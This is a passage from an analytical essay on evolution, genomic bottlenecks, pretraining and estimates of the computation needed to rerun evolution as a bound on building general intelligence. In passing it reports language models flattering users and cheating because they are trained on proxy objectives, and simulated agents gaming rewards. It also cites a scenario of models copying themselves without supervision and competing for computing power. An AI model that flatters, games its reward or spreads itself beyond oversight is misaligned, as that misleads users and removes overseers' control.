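Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, use a simple formula to show why selection favours being born competent:

p(t+1) = p(t) · [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Suppose an animal that handles every situation wrongly has a 10% chance of dying each day, and that this risk falls in proportion to the share of situations it handles correctly. An animal that gets 98% right from birth has a 94% chance of surviving its first 30 days, but one that gets only 50% right for the whole month has a 21% chance. The first animal's genes will spread even if the second would eventually have learned to do just as well.

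This also suggests that a machine can do without some of what evolution provided. A network can give billions of wrong answers in training without harm, so it doesn't need to be competent at the start. It may still need the structure that helps animals learn quickly, which is the more important part of Zador's argument. By a common estimate, a child hears about 100 million words by early adolescence, while Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, around 100,000 times as many words.

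The human genome is too small for evolution to have passed on a complete list of the brain's connections. The genome has about 3 billion DNA letters, and each is one of four kinds, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. Zador puts the brain at 10^11 neurons and about 10^14 connections. Identifying one neuron out of 10^11 takes 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

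| | Information, in bits | Approximate storage |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring of the worm *C. elegans* (302 neurons) | 9 × 10^4 | 11 kilobytes |
| Genome of the same worm | 2 × 10^8 | 25 megabytes |
| Human genome | 6 × 10^9 | 750 megabytes |
| Parameters of Llama 3 70B, at 16 bits each | 1.1 × 10^12 | 140 gigabytes |
| Wiring of the human brain | 3.7 × 10^15 | 460 terabytes |

The worm's genome could list every connection, and worms of the same strain do have nearly identical wiring. The human genome can only supply rules for growing a brain. Even 750 megabytes is generous, because, as *Lost in translation* notes, it assumes that every DNA letter matters to the brain. Llama's parameters can hold nearly 200 times as much. (If the training code is the genome's true counterpart, as Byrnes holds, the comparison goes the other way, since a few thousand lines of code take up less than a megabyte.)

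The genome's size therefore limits how much information evolution can have built into a newborn brain. But that information could still have been hard to find. A search for even 100 bits can be hopeless without a path of small improvements, and we can't infer from the genome's size whether such a path existed.

The essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, is sceptical that evolution used this limited space for an exceptionally good learning rule. Since 1949 researchers have proposed many rules that real neurons could follow. None has done better than backpropagation, the usual method of calculating the slopes for gradient descent, and most have done worse. This is weak evidence against such a rule, because nobody knows what rule the brain uses.

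### Growing a network from a small genome

Zador called the mismatch between genome and brain a genomic bottleneck and suggested that it might be an advantage. A learner with too much freedom can fit its past experience exactly and still predict badly. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, but a flexible enough formula can fit those numbers perfectly and then give 42. A regulariser is any limit that pushes a learner towards simpler answers. A small genome may be one, because it has no room to specify wiring that suits only a few special cases. Some fish and amphibians have far larger genomes than ours, which suggests to Zador that ours could have been larger if that had been useful.

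Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea with two networks. A small one, the "genome", receives labels for two units of a larger one and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair builds the whole of the larger network, which stands for the brain. They were looking for a genome G that makes

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

as small as possible, where E₀ is the large network's error before it has had any training of its own, H is the size of the genome and γ sets how much size matters. In practice they fixed the size and reduced the error. They trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce the result, rebuilt the large one from it, and repeated this hundreds of times.

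A genome of 1,973 parameters built a network of 636,010 parameters for recognising handwritten digits. The network identified 94% of digits correctly with no further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. Shuffling its connections reduced its accuracy to chance, so the genome had encoded specific wiring. For colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a genome 92 times smaller than its network gave 76% accuracy before further training, compared with 89% after full training.

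But after their head start, the networks improved at the same rate as networks that began at random, so in this test the bottleneck did not lead to the rapid learning Zador had hoped for. The results for new tasks were mixed. A genome for digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes. A genome for the photographs, with 92 times fewer parameters than the entire trained network, helped with house numbers as much as copying that network did. When the researchers transferred only the first two layers, the genome worked better than direct copying.

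In one experiment, simulated cheetahs earned a reward for moving forward. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid on their backs, while those built from a genome ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, both kinds did badly at first, but the cheetahs built from a genome recovered much sooner because the others had to unlearn tricks that no longer worked. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly suggests that compression through a genome filters out errors that people would never make.

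*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) adds some evidence about why. It describes networks that gain new modules as they learn a series of tasks. Under direct training, the newest modules had complicated wiring that was hard to compress, but when a small genome generated the wiring, every module stayed simple. Simple wiring doesn't guarantee good performance on new problems, though.

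The cheetah experiment is the best support here for the idea that a limit can force a learner to find general rules. But the experiment limited inherited information, not energy, and an engineer can impose that limit without evolution. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for the genome as well as the brain, because evolution would have been too slow.

### Pretraining as a stand-in for evolution

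Zador thought "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as "supervised learning" for training a network, because a network that starts with random weights has to get from training everything that an animal gets from both evolution and learning. For an animal, evolution is a slow outer loop that prepares it to learn, and its lifetime is a fast inner loop in which it learns.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar comparison in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, and Karpathy said that engineers have no idea how to run the evolutionary process that made this possible. They can instead train a network to imitate documents from the internet. He called this step, known as pretraining, "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a model some knowledge and intelligence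 before reinforcement learning begins. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a reward if it works, and becomes more likely to do it again.

Karpathy had worked without that starting point at OpenAI, on a program that was supposed to learn to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it hardly ever earned the rewards it needed to learn. Engineers now train such programs on top of a language model. Suppose a task takes 20 steps. If a random action is right one time in ten, the program will succeed about once in 10^20 attempts. If a pretrained model gets each step right 80% of the time, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts, which is often enough to learn from.

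Patel objected that evolution had to fit its results into a few gigabytes of DNA at most, so it gave animals a way to acquire knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that during pretraining a model also develops procedures for solving problems, including the ability to learn from examples in its input. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures, because he suspects that models rely too much on memory and do badly when a problem is unlike anything on the internet. His reasoning is close to Zador's case for a bottleneck.

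Learning from the input is the nearest thing a language model has to learning within a lifetime. Patel calculated that Llama 3 70B keeps about 0.07 bits for each token it reads in pretraining. It stores 320 kilobytes for each token of its input, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared what a model retains from pretraining to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and its input to working memory. Unlike an animal's learning, what a model learns from its input does not normally carry over to the next conversation.

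### Sutton's disagreement

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, told Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that imitation is the wrong place to start. He argues that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, but not what would happen if it acted. It has no goal, so nothing makes one statement better than another, and without a standard of truth he does not see how what it has learned can count as prior knowledge. He thinks animals learn by trying things and by predicting what comes next, and that nothing in nature resembles training on correct answers. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said. He also said that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

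Patel answered that training does check a model's predictions, against the next token. Sutton replied that the next token shows what the model should output, not how the world responds. The difference is real but smaller than he suggests, because people write down what happened when they tried things. A model that predicts the results section of a chemistry paper has learned something about chemicals, even without doing experiments. Karpathy's experience with web pages also suggests that imitation works as a starting point, whether or not the result counts as knowledge.

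They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, because it takes many steps, from making bait to preparing the meat safely. Each generation, he argues, has to imitate its elders and perhaps improve on them slightly. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. Karpathy doubts that people use reinforcement learning much for intellectual problems. Zvi disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, mainly because treating people as reinforcement learners helps him predict what they will do.

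Sutton's position explains squirrels more convincingly than it explains general intelligence. If general intelligence means handling most problems that people can handle, much of it depends on what people learn from one another. Sutton also expects language models to run out of human data and be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience. Patel replied that such systems might themselves begin as language models. Sutton conceded that this was possible in principle, but said that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost out.

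### What human text passes on

A model that learns from human text inherits something from evolution without having evolved, because evolved brains produced the arguments, proofs, recipes, jokes, and corrections of other people's mistakes that the text contains. People also chose what was worth writing down, so the model doesn't have to discover from raw experience which features of the world matter. A child inherits both genes and culture, while the model inherits an enormous amount of culture but no genes.

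This inheritance is uneven, because text records the newest part of human intelligence much better than the oldest. Zador quotes Moravec as saying that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain contain a billion years of experience, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People write a great deal about abstract matters but rarely explain how to keep their balance or pick up a cup, because readers can already do these things.

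This may explain why machines have not developed in the order Zador expected. In 2019 he thought that networks were nowhere near a four-year-old's language and reasoning, and that matching a mouse was a sensible first step towards matching a person. Language models have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Patel mentioned to Sutton, without first matching a mouse's abilities.

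Training on human data weakens the claim that machine learning has no substitute for a long evolutionary history. But if a model succeeds because it learned from what evolved minds produced, its success doesn't show that search could have produced the same abilities without that data.

### A training objective and a struggle to survive

In pretraining, the error for each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth gives 3 bits. Training lowers the average error over trillions of tokens. Chiel and colleagues point out that such a system weights things by how often they occur, not by how much they matter. An animal needs to treat a snake as important even if it meets only one in its life.

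Karpathy argues in *The space of minds* that survival pushes animals towards general ability in a way that training does not. Animals face many kinds of challenge, some of them from clever opponents, and failing at any one can mean death. A language model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" stays in use. Selection for survival and training for average performance can favour different learners. Suppose an animal has to get through 20 dangers. One that always handles 19 of them but never the twentieth has an average success rate of 95%, but it is certain to die. One that handles each danger 90% of the time has a lower average, but it survives with a probability of 0.9^20, or 12%.

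This is a good explanation of why models have odd gaps in their abilities. It is too strong as an argument about general intelligence, because an animal only has to cope with the dangers of its own way of life. Moles, for example, survive although they can hardly see. An engineer who wanted fewer gaps could also score a model on its worst task, which doesn't require survival pressure.

Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, considers the difference decisive. Zare argues that language models make false statements, flatter and cheat because engineers train them on substitutes for what the engineers want, such as a likely next word instead of a true one, or a high rating instead of a helpful answer. Evolution had no such substitute because it selected organisms by survival itself. Zare therefore proposes to abandon gradient descent and rewards, and to let small programs mutate and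 compete for a limited supply of computational energy. Programs that process information efficiently would persist, and the others would dissolve. Zare expects analogical reasoning and curiosity to emerge from this process.

The proposal is theoretical, and Zare gives little reason to expect it to produce reasoning in particular. Bacteria have survived for billions of years without reasoning. Zare also concedes that someone has to design the rule by which programs gain and lose energy. That rule is in effect a scoring rule, and programs could evolve to exploit its flaws. Even if they didn't, nothing would make them useful to people, which was the purpose of the substitutes.

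In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), the biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argue that some things matter to an organism because it has to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive. This lets it pick out what is relevant from endless possible considerations and turn a vague predicament into a definite problem. An algorithm, they say, can start only after somebody has defined the problem. They conclude that no algorithm can fully capture what organisms do. If they are right, training could not produce it either.

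If Jaeger and colleagues are right, a computer will never be an agent in the way a living thing is. It might still be able to solve unfamiliar problems. Language models often identify what is relevant to a vague request, perhaps because human writing is full of examples of people doing so. Jaeger and colleagues also attribute this ability to every organism, including bacteria, so it can't explain why some organisms are so much more intelligent than others.

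Reinforcement learning makes training more like survival. Zador describes evolution itself as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. A model can practise on mathematical problems whose answers a program can check, and Sutton accepted that such a model has a goal. He did not think the same method would teach it about the physical world, where it would have to learn the consequences of its actions. When a program learns Go by playing against itself, it and its opponent improve together, as predators and prey do. But people still choose the game and the reward, and a learner may earn the reward without doing what they wanted, as the tumbling cheetahs did.

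### Selection by firms and customers

Companies also compete for users of their AI models. Karpathy writes that "commercial evolution" shapes the models more than biological evolution does. Companies test versions of a model on large numbers of people and keep the versions that bring users back, which he thinks is why models flatter. The same competition can reward breadth, because customers bring many kinds of work and may leave for a model that handles more of it.

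In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree that markets can meet Lewontin's three conditions. Products differ, new ones descend from old ones, and customers' choices determine which lines continue. They ask whether this will make AI selfish, as the researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023, but the differences they find between markets and nature also matter here.

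Engineers partly direct the variation in a market, because they have some idea of what a change will do. They can also replace a whole design at once, while evolution mostly has to modify existing ones. Good ideas spread between competitors. After Google's researchers published the transformer, rival companies built their own models with it, whereas an elephant can't acquire a useful gene from a crow. A failed company's methods can also survive in other companies' products, while most of an extinct species' distinctive traits disappear with it.

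People also control which models get successors. Boudry and Friederich compare this with domestication. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and reproduced. Breeders have made dogs gentle or fierce as they wished, and the effects of selection on AI likewise depend on what developers and customers want. This would change if models began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral and consider dangerous.

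Market selection has also had very few generations. If companies had picked the best of 1,000 designs 20 times in a row, each choice would have supplied about 10 bits of information, for a total of about 200, compared with the trillion bits in the parameters of Llama 3 70B. This doesn't limit progress to 200 bits, because engineers learn more from each product than whether it sold. But the small total suggests that competition mostly chooses among abilities that design, gradient descent and human data have already produced.

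## What it would cost to run evolution again

The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on computers being able to repeat, in a reasonable time, the selection that led to humans. Most of the computation would go into testing, because each generation contains many organisms, and a search for intelligence has to let each candidate brain develop, learn and act before scoring it. The number of generations is a smaller obstacle. Yampolskiy quotes a calculation that there have been about a trillion since life began, and a phone's processor takes more steps than that in an hour.

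Researchers count this work in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. A job of 10^20 FLOP takes 100 seconds on a computer that runs at 10^18 FLOP/s and about 28 hours on one a thousand times slower, but the total work is the same. Some estimates of the computation needed to rerun evolution give a speed and others a total, so they are easy to confuse.

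### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom leave out evolution before nervous systems appeared, because engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry that supplies cells with energy. Their neuron count starts with insects, of which about 10^19 are alive at any time. They assume every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, which is generous because most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiply by ten to allow for all other animals. Humans add little to the total because, before farming, they had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

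The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the amount of detail. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical currents, needs 1.2 million, and more detailed models need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much again. Models that treat groups of neurons as units need 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one. The full range is therefore from about 1 to about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. Fitting a billion years into one year of computing multiplies the required speed by 10^9:

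- lowest: 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP/s
- highest: 10^25 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom report that running evolution again would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Their highest figure is right, but the lowest seems to be a thousand times too small, because it would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes.

They also claimed that even a century of progress at the existing rate would not be enough, and the corrected figure makes this claim more secure. The fastest computer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, reaching 10^31 FLOP/s would take almost exactly a century, while reaching the corrected figure of 10^34 would take about 120 years.

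A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total work is between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. If the engineers took ten years instead of one, they could use a computer a tenth as fast, but the total would not change.

### Counting worms

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reached nearly the same total as Shulman and Bostrom's lowest figure by counting worms. She wanted to know how much computation it might take to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and she used evolution as a rough upper limit. Sempere, in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes her calculation. She assumed that 10^21 nematodes, which are tiny worms, were alive at any time, and that each one's nervous system performed about 10^4 FLOP/s. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.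 So

10^21 × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP.

Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, would add almost as much computation per second, but people did not exist for nearly all of that time.

Cotra's speeds for worms and humans are consistent with each other. The best-studied nematode has about 5,000 synapses and a human has 10^14 to 10^15, so her figures imply about two operations per second per synapse in the worm and one to ten in the human. The number of worms is less certain. Her source put it between 10^20 and 10^22, which could change the answer tenfold in either direction.

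The agreement between the two estimates is partly luck, because Cotra counted worms and Shulman and Bostrom counted mostly insects. Their lowest figure assumes that one operation a second can reproduce what a neuron does. If an engineer had to simulate neurons in detail, the total could be billions of times higher.

### From operations to energy

The training of Llama 3 70B, the Meta model whose energy use was compared earlier with a brain's, shows how efficient real chips are. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so training the model's 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This used about 9 million kilowatt-hours, or 3 × 10^13 joules, which works out to about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per joule.

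At this efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would use 5 × 10^29 joules, or 5 × 10^11 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). People used 539 exajoules in 2010, so a rerun would need as much energy as the world would use in nearly a billion years at the 2010 rate. Nvidia's specifications imply that its newer B200 chip performs about 2 × 10^12 operations per joule at full speed, but a rerun would still need about 80 million years of the world's energy.

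Training runs are also far smaller than 10^41 FLOP. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, the largest figure it had then published for any model. A rerun of evolution would take about 200 trillion times as much. Companies have probably trained larger models since, but a rerun would still take about 2 trillion times as much computation as a training run a hundred times larger than Grok 4's.

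Better chips alone could not make a rerun practical. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses at least k·T·ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe an estimate by the researcher Ege Erdil that one FLOP involves 100 to 1,000 erasures. If so, even an ordinary computer running at Landauer's limit would need roughly 50 to 500 years of the world's energy use to perform 10^41 FLOP. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less. Without them, engineers would need a search that takes far fewer operations.

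### Winfield's energy estimate

The roboticist Alan Winfield began with energy instead of operations. Winfield's *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence, the singularity and simulationism* uses the formula

E = g × p × e

where g is the number of generations, p is the number of candidates in each, and e is the energy used to test one candidate. Winfield guesses that testing something as complex as a human brain would use 0.1 exajoules. He also guesses, "very optimistically", that the generations, candidates, species evolving together and failed runs multiply to a million. The total is 100,000 exajoules, or nearly 200 years of world energy use at the 2010 rate.

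A million tests is very few for rerunning evolution. Winfield's *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* describes a typical experiment that takes 100,000 tests (1,000 generations of 100 candidates) to evolve a robot controller with perhaps 100 artificial neurons. The paper assumes that our mammal ancestors lived for 750 million generations in populations of 10,000, or 7.5 trillion animals in total.

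The guess of 0.1 exajoules per test, on the other hand, may be much too high. The robot experiment uses about 9,000 kilojoules on a desktop computer, or 90 joules per test. Winfield estimates that simulating a human brain would use 10^10 to 10^12 times as much energy as simulating a nematode's. He doesn't show how he arrived at 0.1 exajoules, but it is about 10^10 times 9,000 kilojoules. If that is how he got it, he scaled up the whole experiment as though it were one test. Scaling up 90 joules instead would bring the total for a million tests down to between 1 and 90 exajoules, or about 15 hours to two months of world energy use.

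Winfield points out that larger brains would also need longer tests, which would raise the total further. His two guesses are probably wrong in opposite directions, so the 200-year figure is weak evidence about the resources needed to evolve intelligence.

Winfield also estimated how much energy natural evolution used. For a lower bound, he added up the food energy our direct ancestors consumed through seven stages, from single cells to early humans, guessing most of the population sizes. He gives 8,000 exajoules, but the entries in his table multiply to only about 800, less than two years of the world's modern energy use. For an upper bound, he used all the energy photosynthesis has ever captured, about 5.7 × 10^12 exajoules.

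The bounds differ by nearly ten orders of magnitude because nobody knows how much other life had to exist for humans to evolve. Our ancestors ate other organisms, and those organisms depended on others. Many flowering plants, for instance, need insects to pollinate them. Winfield thinks it is almost certainly impossible to work out which species were necessary.

### The world outside the brain

Sempere objects that Cotra counted only neurons. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so a simulation also has to include the animal's surroundings. Training a program to play Go, for example, requires simulating the board as well as running the program.

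His two examples of simulated worlds seem at first to require little computation. He estimates that the game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, running it for the whole history of nervous systems would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running a computer that simulates the Earth's atmosphere would add 4 × 10^29. Either addition would be negligible beside 10^41.

But one game of Minecraft cannot hold 10^21 animals. If each copy could hold a hundred, simulating the world would take 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s per animal, half a million times as much as simulating a worm's nervous system, and the total would rise to about 5 × 10^46 FLOP. For an animal with a human brain, the world would add very little to the 10^15 FLOP/s needed for the brain itself. Sempere's objection is therefore strongest for the early part of evolution, when animals had tiny brains. A worm may need a much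 simpler world than a Minecraft player does, though, since it finds its way mostly by taste, smell and touch.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose, goes much further. Evolution changes DNA, and a nerve signal affects which DNA survives in the same way as a heartbeat does, by helping the animal live and breed. So neurons deserve no special place in the count, and the blogger thinks a true upper bound would include every molecule. There are about 10^28 atoms in a person. Allowing for 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for the rest of life and its surroundings, 10^16 seconds and one operation per atom per second gives 10^60 FLOP. (The essay says 10^70, but its own factors multiply to 10^60.)

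The blogger is right that brains alone don't determine which animals survive, but that doesn't mean a simulation has to include every atom. A few lines of arithmetic can predict where a thrown stone will land without modeling its atoms. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one most like nature. They suggest building a world that rewards abstract reasoning instead of fast instincts or sharp eyesight. They also consider putting the evolving brains into robots, which would make a simulated world unnecessary. But robots can't run faster than real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years to repeat.

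Other estimates treat all life as a computer that processes DNA, and don't count the computation in brains. Yampolskiy quotes one by Matt Mahoney, who assumes 10^31 cells with about 10^6 DNA letters each, copied every 10^6 seconds for three billion years. That comes to 10^48 copying operations, or 10^50 operations including cells' use of genes to make proteins. Mahoney calculated that the world's computers, which he put at 10^20 operations a second, could match life's computing power by about 2080 if their own power kept growing tenfold every five years.

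In 2080 the computers would only be as fast as the living world, so a rerun would still take three billion years. At the same rate of growth, it would take nearly another half century for computers to become fast enough to finish it in one year. Mahoney's estimate also consists mostly of bacteria copying themselves, which an engineer trying to build a mind would have little reason to simulate.

### What sunlight allows

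Energy can also limit how much computing evolution could have done. Ahuja and Schmidt explain how Erdil calculated this.

1. The Earth has about 4 × 10^24 joules a year to use.
2. At the Landauer limit for 3 kelvins, the temperature of empty space, this is enough to erase 10^47 bits a year.
3. The Earth is about 100 times warmer than that, which removes two orders of magnitude.
4. One FLOP needs 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three more.
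5. Real systems are far less efficient than the limit, which removes four or five.
6. Most of the energy did nothing for evolution, which removes another two or three.

These steps leave between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil used 10^36, which gives 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of living things. They got 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the human brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 using the whole body's, and proposed the lower figure as an upper bound. They published this as an unpolished draft, and there is reason to doubt the bound. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 operations from each joule. At that efficiency, the Earth's whole energy supply would allow 2 × 10^47 FLOP over a billion years. Their figure can be right only if brains received less than a millionth of that energy. That may be true, but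 a figure that depends on it is an estimate rather than an upper bound.

Winfield's figure for photosynthesis gives a safer limit. Plants and other organisms capture about 3,000 exajoules a year. If brains as efficient as ours had received all of that energy for 600 million years, they could have performed about 10^44 FLOP. With a thousandth of it, they could have performed about 10^41, so Cotra's estimate is at least plausible. Shulman and Bostrom's highest figure, 3 × 10^51, is far more than brains could have performed. It is the computation needed to simulate neurons in great detail on a computer, which can be much more than the neurons themselves perform.

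Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself. Winfield estimates that simulating a nematode's nervous system uses about 2,000 times as much energy as the living worm. He suspects that simulating any complex system takes more energy than the real thing. But a flight simulator uses far less energy than an airliner, because it leaves out everything that doesn't matter to the pilot.

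| Estimate | What it counts | Total | Orders of magnitude above Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Worms' nervous systems | 10^41 FLOP | 14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | All neurons, from the simplest to the most detailed models | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP | 15 to 25 |
| Erdil | The Earth's energy supply | 10^45 FLOP | 18 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | The same, at the efficiency of a human body or brain | 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 FLOP | 14 |
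| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* | Every atom | 10^60 FLOP | 33 |

### Failed runs

All these figures are for a single run, and a second run might not produce intelligence. If one run in a thousand succeeds, engineers should expect to need about a thousand runs. If only one planet in 10^1000 succeeds, as in Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario, no computer could ever repeat the evolution of intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil put the correction for luck at up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to as much as 10^47. Erdil also argued that no correction may be necessary, because if the abilities that matter all evolved in the last 10 million years, that period is probably too short to have contained a hard step.

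Engineers can avoid some of this computation by saving their work. Suppose intelligence requires five developments in a row, and a population has a one in ten chance of making each before it reaches a dead end. A search that always restarts from the beginning will succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. If the engineers save the population after each development and return to that point after a failure, they need about ten attempts at each stage, or 50 in all. But they have to recognise which population has made the important development, perhaps long before it does anything intelligent.

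### How much an engineer could save

An engineer trying to evolve intelligence could leave out much of what natural selection did, because natural selection was not directed at that goal. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of the endless competition between immune systems and parasites. In nature, mutations that have always been lethal also keep occurring, and nothing uses the effects of one mutation to predict those of similar ones. An engineer could avoid those lethal mutations, set problems that gradually get harder, and use tests much shorter than an animal's life.

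Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25" orders of magnitude. Saving five would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, about two billion times what Grok 4 needed. Saving ten would leave 10^31, still 20,000 times what Grok 4 needed. Saving 25 would leave 10^16, which a good phone could do in a few hours. Cotra assumed that better methods could save at most five orders of magnitude.

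We can't tell from smaller problems which figure is right. In the 100-bit string example, partial credit cut the number of trials from about 10^30 to about 1,250, a reduction of about 27 orders of magnitude. But the program could give partial credit only because it could compare each string with the answer. Nobody has such an answer for general intelligence, so the possible reduction depends on how well engineers can recognise small steps towards it. People may also have to do some of the scoring. Yampolskiy points out that only human users could properly score something like an operating system, and waiting for them would slow every generation.

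Some of what looks like waste may also have been useful. Many biologists think parasites are one reason animals reproduce sexually, since offspring with new combinations of genes are harder for parasites to attack. Sex also lets selection gain information much faster. An engineer can add recombination to a program without adding parasites, but only because biologists already know that recombination matters. There may be other benefits that nobody has noticed, and an engineer might remove them along with the waste.

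The savings from different shortcuts may also overlap. If shorter tests and a narrower goal would each cut the computation needed for the search by a factor of a thousand, using both might cut it by less than a factor of a million, because both may remove some of the same work. Short tests can also select for the wrong thing. In a one-minute test, a candidate with good reflexes will beat one that learns slowly but eventually understands a great deal. Byrnes guessed that an early human-like learner would need weeks or months before anyone could judge it.

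### The 2026 reassessments of Cotra's forecast

The evolution estimate was one of six "anchors" in Cotra's forecast. The others were based on the human brain, the learning it does in a lifetime and the size of the human genome, and their middle estimates ranged from 10^27 to 10^37 FLOP. Cotra gave evolution a weight of 10% and compared the combined estimate with the expected growth in computing. She estimated a 50% chance that companies could afford to train a transformative AI by about 2052.

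Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in 2026, concludes that this date was about twenty years too late. It relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's assumptions with newer data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected "effective" computing power, which includes improvements in algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in the algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she had assumed. She had based that assumption mainly on one study of image recognition, and had said that she spent less time on the assumption than on any other part of the model. With the newer figures, a later version of her model gives a date of about 2030.

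None of this supports the evolution estimate in particular. As Astral Codex Ten acknowledges, using only the human brain would have given almost the same date, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The essay also gives the evolution figure as 10^45 FLOP, which is Erdil's number, not Cotra's.

Critics replied that what nematodes computed has no bearing on how humans evolved, so including nematodes should have cast doubt on the whole method. They argued that averaging guesses helps only if each comes from a sound method. Yudkowsky had objected earlier that new ideas would make such calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten answers that no such idea has appeared and that progress came mostly from more computing power, much as Cotra expected. The critics think models that reason at length before answering are the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Others respond that this reasoning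 quickly becomes expensive, so it has not greatly changed the overall trend.

The critics seem right that the worm count is little help in estimating how much computation intelligence requires. It may still be a fair estimate of the computation needed to rerun evolution, but faster progress in AI hardly affects that amount. Growth of 10.7-fold a year can't be extrapolated to close a gap of 14 orders of magnitude in about 14 years. More than half of each year's growth, counted in orders of magnitude, comes from extra computing power, and companies would need more energy than the world produces to keep adding it until the gap closed. The rest comes from better ways to train neural networks by gradient descent, which don't reduce the computation needed to simulate a worm.

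### What the cost says about other methods

Suppose someone sorts a pack of 52 cards by shuffling it until the cards happen to be in order. This takes about 8 × 10^67 shuffles on average, while a person can sort the pack by hand in a few minutes. The number of shuffles is an upper bound on the work needed, since the method would eventually succeed, but we can't tell from it how much work the best method needs.

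The computation needed to rerun evolution is an upper bound on the computation needed to produce general intelligence, provided that evolution was not extremely lucky. Shulman and Bostrom note that evolution is one way to produce intelligence, but not necessarily the only way or the easiest. Winfield and Yampolskiy are right that a literal rerun is infeasible, but engineers might still evolve intelligence with a search that needs far less computation, or build it without evolution. Even Meandering Moose, who gives the highest estimate, sees little reason to think that AI developers will need that much computation.

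This doesn't help supporters of the argument from evolution much either. To defend the version that relies on evolutionary algorithms, they would have to show that better search can reduce the computation required by at least 14 orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown this. Shulman and Bostrom rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty, which doesn't depend on an estimate of how much computation a rerun would take.

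Language models have acquired many human abilities with about a hundred-trillionth of the computation in Cotra's estimate, but that figure leaves out the computation needed to evolve the people who wrote their training text.

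## What evolution in computers has produced

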